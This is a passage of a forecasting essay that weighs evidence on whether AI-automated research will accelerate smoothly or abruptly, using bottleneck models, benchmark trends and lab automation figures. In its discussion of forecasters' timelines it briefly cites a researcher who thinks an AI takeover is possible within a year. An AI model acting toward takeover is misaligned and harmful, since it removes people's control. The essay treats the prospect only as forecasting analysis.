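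The example leaves out that better AI also takes over new tasks, which would make the loop stronger while automation is spreading. But it holds the return to research constant, which may overstate the loop's strength, since good ideas could become harder to find at a faster rate than they have so far.

A weak loop also doesn't prevent a lab from reaching 94 per cent. Staff, chips and human ideas can keep improving AI until the loop is strong enough to continue without them, provided they last that long. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the size of the economy may limit how fast computing power can grow. If that growth slows while half of the research still depends on people, the loop will be too weak to compensate.

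A loop strength above 1 also need not produce an abrupt acceleration. In the simplest version of the model, if the loop strength is 1.2 and efficiency first doubles in six months, the next doubling takes about 5.2 months, and the pace of progress takes almost two years to double. At a strength of 1.5, the pace takes about ten months to double. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that the time needed to go once around the loop, which these calculations leave out, also limits growth. Growth cannot become nearly vertical unless that time falls rapidly towards zero, which is hard to imagine while each new model still needs a long training run.

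### When computing power keeps the loop weak

At σ = 0.5 in the table, the loop always has less than half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Full automation doesn't help, because by then the supply of chips limits research. If this describes AI labs, Naam's conclusion would hold at every stage of automation until labs got more chips.

Evidence on how well labour can replace computing power is poor. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a model to them. Their method relies on changes in relative prices, because a lab that can easily swap researchers and computing power should shift towards computing power when it gets relatively cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty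 is that experiments may need more computing power as the models under study get larger, so an amount that was enough in 2020 could be too little now.

Labs spend heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 per cent. This shows that experiments are valuable, but a lab might spend just as much on them even if better researchers could learn the same things from a tenth as many experiments.

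Training compute can also limit progress, because some improvements to algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm is useful only up to a level set by the lab's training compute. A lab with fixed hardware could then automate all of its research and discover excellent algorithms, and its models could still stop improving. But they also suggest that labs may have found algorithms that suit ever-larger training runs because they expected to have ever more chips. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, labs might look for algorithms that suit the hardware they have.

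More chips would loosen both limits, and better AI can help pay for them. A company with a more capable model earns more, buys more computing power and uses it to build a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this commercial loop adds to the research loop, so the total could exceed 1 even if neither does alone. But raising money and building data centres takes longer than changing an algorithm, and people can stop it. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A loop that depends on construction is therefore more likely to produce smooth than abrupt acceleration.

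### Bottlenecks count in both directions

Critics of the defence based on Amdahl's law reply that the same law may keep the gains small later. If bottlenecks explain why AI that writes most of a lab's code has not transformed its research, the last few tasks that AI can't do might also hold back a lab that has automated nearly everything else.

The reply is correct. In the table, with σ = 1 and 99 per cent of the work automated, the loop's strength falls from 1.50 to 0.82 when AI gets ten times faster. By then the last 1 per cent of the work takes half the total time, so further gains in speed on the rest matter much less. An acceleration could begin at 94 per cent automation and then fade without AI getting any worse.

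Bottlenecks can also arise in the algorithms themselves. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, making that one ten times more efficient makes the whole only 1.8 times more efficient. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and think this is likely to cause growth spurts that stall unless AI also starts to improve the harder parts. This kind of bottleneck could stop progress even in a lab that had no human researchers left.

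In a July note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that an acceleration might fizzle out if data or computing power runs short, or if AI improves only at particular algorithms or at research itself. They don't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Amdahl's law therefore supports a forecast of acceleration only when combined with several assumptions about the tasks that AI has not yet taken over.

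AI must eventually do nearly all research tasks well enough to be useful, and the work left to people must keep shrinking as AI gets faster. At σ = 1 in the table, the loop sustains itself at tenfold speed only if people still have to do less than about 2.4 hours of what was once a forty-hour week. At a hundredfold speed, the limit is about 15 minutes. Easier substitution between tasks would relax these limits, but if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a fixed amount of work that only people can do would eventually stop the acceleration.

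For the acceleration to be abrupt, AI must also take over the remaining tasks at about the same time. That is more likely if many of them require a single ability that AI lacks. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but has long argued that present models lack basic learning capabilities and that this limits their productivity. If one such gap explains why AI struggles with most of the remaining work, closing it could automate much of that work within one or two model generations. If planning, judgement and coordination are hard for unrelated reasons, AI will probably take them over one at a time.

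For AI research to accelerate later, AI must take over people's existing work faster than new work for them appears. In the future that Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", new work appears as fast as AI takes over the old. The remaining delay must also come from work that skill can speed up or avoid. A better researcher can't make a three-week experiment finish in an hour on the same chips, but might learn the same thing from a smaller experiment.

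Sceptics who expect the loop to stay weak must defend the opposite claims about the same tasks. Lambert does this by arguing that the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that AI is much better at improving existing methods than at finding the next new approach. His argument would hold equally well if the present loop were three times as strong as Naam estimates.

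## Which observations separate smooth from abrupt acceleration

Smooth and abrupt acceleration imply nearly the same uplift for 2026, so measuring it more precisely won't help much to tell them apart. They differ more in how fast the share of research still done by people shrinks, how well AI does work that needs judgement, whether each new model adds more uplift than the last, how much progress a lab gets from the same chips, and whether progress keeps speeding up.

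### The work people still do

If acceleration is smooth, AI should take over tasks one at a time over many years, while new work for people keeps appearing. If it is abrupt, AI should take over seemingly unrelated kinds of work within one or two model generations, leaving people very little work.

The share of work that people still lead should distinguish smooth from abrupt acceleration sooner than uplift does. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research in August 2026, so people led 74 per cent. Suppose people's share falls to 49 per cent by February 2027 and 24 per cent by August on an abrupt path, but to 60 and then 52 per cent on a smooth one. If AI did its share instantly, strict Amdahl's law would cap uplift in February at 2.0 on the abrupt path and 1.7 on the smooth one, and a trial would struggle to detect that difference. People's shares would differ by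 11 percentage points in February and 28 in August.

Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The same figures would also fit a curve that levels off well before that.

Data from OpenAI looks more like smooth acceleration than abrupt acceleration. Its agents are about three times as likely to succeed at some kinds of research work as at others. Naam also found that between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks these agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolated benchmarks implied.

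A measure of automation based on a fixed list of tasks from 2024 leaves out work people have taken on since, so it overstates how complete automation is. When an AI model rates who led the work, as Claude partly did at Anthropic, its ratings may drift from one version to the next. A lab could avoid both problems by having people rate a random sample of each month's work, including any kinds of work that did not exist a year earlier.

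### Judgement without a score

On both views, AI should be worse at judgement than at coding in 2026. The smooth view is that its judgement will lag for years wherever nobody can check the answer quickly, while the abrupt view is that it will soon catch up, perhaps because one missing ability explains most of the gap.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. In the original chart, the time horizon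 of leading models had doubled every four months.

The models did badly on two tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised, and few forecasters on either side would have been. Even *AI 2027* puts superhuman coding before superhuman research.

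A count of useful designs also can't show improvement until it rises above zero. Models could go from hopeless designs to nearly useful ones without changing the count, and then produce many useful ones a few months later. To separate the two views, METR would need to grade the models' designs on a scale, and grade some human designs on the same scale.

Earlier tests found similar weaknesses. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

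Anthropic's finer-grained test, TASTE, has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model must pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten points either way, so its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from no better than guessing to most of the way to the human rate.

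### TasteVal: judgement with a score

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a narrower kind of judgement and got a far more impressive result. They gave 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, eight research problems in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning language models. Each model described an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (a chip widely used in AI research) and reported the outcome, and the model decided what to try next. Because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for every model, being a better programmer gave a model no advantage.

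Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits with the same AI coder. The experts could not use AI to choose experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

The main measure is chip time, so if the best expert used 40 hours of it to reach a result and a model uses 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then, with an interval from 1.7 to 5 months.

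The abrupt view predicts that kind of change, but two other measures from the same project changed much more smoothly. The quality of a model's final result, ignoring how quickly the model reached it, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear break. Models also got steadily better at predicting the results of experiments. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the present trend they would close 90 per cent of it in October 2030.

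The multiplier can rise much faster than quality because the last improvements to a solution take the longest. Suppose an expert gets 90 per cent of their final improvement in 10 hours and spends another 30 hours on the rest. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 90 per cent has a multiplier of 0.25, because the expert got there in a quarter of the time. A model that matches the expert's final result in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1, which is four times as high, although its result is only 11 per cent better. So the three-month doubling may partly reflect models reaching the level where a small gain in quality saves a lot of chip time.

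### How both results can be true

TasteVal gives the model a question that has already been chosen and a quick, reliable score. A model that tries a bad idea loses a few hours, gets a poor score and tries something else. When METR asked for a new test of AI, the model had to decide what was worth measuring, and it had no score to show whether it was on the right track. A model could therefore be excellent at TasteVal's problems and useless at designing a new test. Nathan Lambert made a similar argument in March, when he wrote that agents are good at improving one number.

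Training probably widens the gap. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, so it is easier to apply to code and mathematics than to choosing a research direction, which may take a year to prove right or wrong.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran one experiment that falls between the two. On four problems, they told the model that a score existed but hid the scores, how they were calculated and the data for checking progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, chance could explain either drop. If the drops are real, hiding the score made both models about half as efficient, but the newer model was still eight or nine times as efficient as the older one, about the same ratio as with the score visible.

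That is mild evidence that judgement with and without a score can improve together. But the experiment gave the models a problem, so it did not test whether they could pick one worth solving. The problem's description was also meant to be clear enough that success wouldn't depend on luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the 540 solutions that models submitted, and found no component that was missing from the published literature. The human experts' submissions had no such component either, so this isn't good evidence that AI lacks originality. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent much. The difference in how they checked results was more telling. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied from run to run, and ignored any single-run gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

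The two results lead to very different forecasts. In Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the AI Futures Model, research taste doubles with about every 8-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index. TasteVal's figure for the period since December 2025 is 4.6 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn used that figure in the model, the probability that better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

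They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments. The interval around the 4.6 estimate, 3.1 to 8.8, also includes the value Kokotajlo was already using. If AI scores on METR's judgement tasks stay near the minimum while TasteVal's multiplier keeps doubling, people will remain the bottleneck and the 88 per cent figure will look far too high.

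### Whether each model adds more than the last

Under Amdahl's law, each further step towards full automation multiplies uplift by a larger factor. In the earlier example of steady automation, uplift grows by a factor of 1.14 in the first year, 1.20 in the third and 1.90 in the last. If automation stalls, the yearly factor drops towards 1.

An increase from 1.14 to 1.20 is too small for any trial so far to detect. The acceleration in the example is also smooth, because it takes seven years. A rising factor is evidence of abrupt acceleration only if the models follow one another quickly.

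In Anthropic's staff polls, the typical estimate of the uplift factor was 2 in November 2025, 4 in March 2026 and 12 in October. It doubled in four months and then tripled in seven, so growth was about 19 per cent a month in the first interval and 17 per cent in the second, which is not an acceleration. The polls used different questions and different respondents, so neither growth rate is reliable.

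METR's pilot, in which people with Fable 5 matched an older model's result 1.8 times as fast, is a better measurement, but one ratio can't show whether ratios are rising. METR would have to repeat the comparison with later models and account for how much more capable each one is, because companies decide what to call a new generation, and the gain in capability from one to the next may be large or small.

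### Progress from the same chips

A software-only intelligence explosion would have to show up as faster progress on a fixed supply of computing power. If chips limit research, progress should follow the supply of chips however good the AI researchers become. Progress could still accelerate smoothly as labs buy more chips.

The cleanest test would be for a lab to build a new model every few months using the same total compute, including experiments, and publish how capable each one was, but no lab does this. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which is some evidence for the abrupt view. METR also found no clear acceleration by August in the public contests on fixed hardware, which is slight evidence against it.

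TasteVal suggests how large the effect could be. Its multiplier works like extra chips, because a researcher who needs half the chip time for each result gets twice as many results from the same hardware. If Opus 5.5 were 2.3 times as efficient as Anthropic's own researchers at choosing experiments, Redwood Research's constants imply that letting it choose them all would make algorithms improve about 1.45 times as fast. But Anthropic's best researchers may well be better than the experts in the study, and labs run many experiments at once, which a test on a single chip doesn't capture.

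Jaffe and Sherburn used the model by Cunningham and colleagues to calculate how strong the self-improvement loop would be if their trend held. In a lab where AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still receive a third of research spending, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. So better use of chips leads to an abrupt acceleration only if people's share of the work also becomes very small.

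Published figures for computing power can mislead because a lab may count only the final training run and not the experiments that led to it. If those experiments used several times as much computing power as before, the finished model's improvement would seem to come from better algorithms, even though much of it came from the extra computing.

### One step or a steepening slope

The most direct evidence of abrupt acceleration would be one increase after another in the pace of progress. A single step up, followed by a steady or slowly rising pace, would be consistent with smooth acceleration.

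So far there has been one clear increase at Anthropic, and part of it may have been a one-time jump, as dprkay suggested.

Another year of scores on Anthropic's capability index would show whether progress is holding steady or speeding up, but six months would be too short to tell reliably. If the current pace holds, scores will rise another 29 points by October 2027. If the pace doubles over the year, they will rise about 42. The two paths would be less than 3 points apart after six months and 13 points apart after the full year.

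Measured acceleration also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI found acceleration across AI models on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, though it had only about a year of older data for comparison. An index built mostly from checkable tasks could keep accelerating even if judgement hardly improved.

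Time horizons can also misrepresent the pace of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 26 models on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series improving at a constant rate would seem to accelerate as its time horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30, and to slow down afterwards.

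Uncertainty about how long people take on tasks is less of a worry for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for it changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, though it could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

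Tests can also become too easy. METR acknowledged that the 38 hard tasks could not establish an upper limit for Mythos 5. Once models solve nearly every task, their scores level off even if their abilities keep growing, so a flattening index in 2027 would not by itself favour the smooth view.

### Cotra's path to superintelligence within a year

In November 2026, Cotra argued from METR's assessment of Anthropic that superintelligence could arrive within a year. Her reasoning goes like this:

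1. Anthropic's AI capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, and AI is now the main reason.
2. By the conversion described earlier, research labour must now be about 10 times as fast.
3. As AI gets better, it will speed up researchers even more, which will make AI improve faster still.
4. If that continues, superintelligence follows within a year.

She compares a tenfold speedup to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

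The first two steps estimate what is happening now. The prediction depends on the third step, that acceleration compounds, and on how fast it compounds. Every case in the next table starts from a doubled pace. The table shows how much progress the following year would bring, measured in years of progress at the old rate.

| What happens to the pace | Progress in the next year, in old-rate years |
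|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 2.0 |
| It doubles over the year | 2.9 |
| It doubles every six months | 4.3 |
| It doubles every three months | 10.8 |

METR's estimate is consistent with every row of the table because it concerns only the starting pace. The claim that acceleration compounds and the sceptics' extrapolation from small uplift therefore both need separate support. Cotra does propose a mechanism for compounding, whereas the sceptics offer none for their extrapolation.

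After the speedup of April 2024, progress showed no clear further acceleration until late 2025. People were responsible for most of that speedup, so there was no reason to expect it to cause further acceleration. Still, anyone who had extrapolated it the way Cotra extrapolates the latest speedup would have been wrong.

Cotra arrived at 10 partly by assuming that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, which works against her third step. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both used to triple each year. For algorithms to keep improving 2.5 times as fast, effort has to grow about 16-fold a year (3 to the power 2.5). If staff and chips still supply a threefold increase, AI must supply slightly more than a fivefold one. With Redwood's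 constants, that requires the labour speedup to grow about 20-fold in a year.

Anthropic's staff polls imply growth of about 6.6-fold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's progress would gradually slow from its doubled pace, even though AI would keep helping more.

Better research taste could make up the difference. If AI directed the experiments and the efficiency of its choices kept doubling every three months, a lab would get 16 times as much out of its chips within a year. That would multiply research effort by about 3.5. Growth in labour speedup would multiply it by another 2.8, making the total increase nearly tenfold, well above the fivefold increase needed. The acceleration would then compound, as Cotra expects. Both inputs are shaky, and they may overlap, because staff who say they are 12 times faster may already be counting the gains from better experiments. Her forecast depends heavily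 on whether TasteVal's trend holds inside a real lab.

Other forecasters drew different dates from the same assessment. Lifland and colleagues now expect that during 2027 AI will become good enough for a lab to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50 per cent. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030 and considers next year plausible, partly because AI has improved so fast at mathematics and other checkable work. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. They all started from a doubled pace, so their dates differ because they disagree about the next few steps.

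### Ranking the observations

The last column of the table gives a rough likelihood ratio for abrupt over smooth acceleration. These ratios are guesses, useful mainly for ranking the observations. For comparison, a doubled pace in late 2026 had a ratio of about 1.4 in the earlier worked example.

Continued acceleration is listed first because it is close to the definition of an abrupt acceleration, but it will also take the longest to become clear. The second and third rows are more useful as warnings.

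| Observation | Smooth view, by late 2027 | Abrupt view, by late 2027 | Latest reading | Ratio if the abrupt prediction comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does progress keep accelerating? | Pace stays near 2 times the old rate | Pace reaches 4 times or more | One increase, to about 2 (METR) | 15 |
| How much work do people still lead? | About half | Less than a quarter | 74 per cent at Anthropic in August 2026 | 8 |
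| Can AI judge well without a score? | Still clearly behind experts | Level with experts at choosing problems | No useful test designs (Newsroom America), but 2.3 times expert efficiency when a score exists (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 5 |
| How much progress comes from the same chips? | Gains mostly follow the supply of chips | Gains speed up on fixed hardware | Faster at Anthropic, no clear change in public contests | 3 |
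| Does each model add more uplift than the last? | Factor stays level or shrinks | Factor rises for several models in a row | No clear rise in staff polls | 2 |
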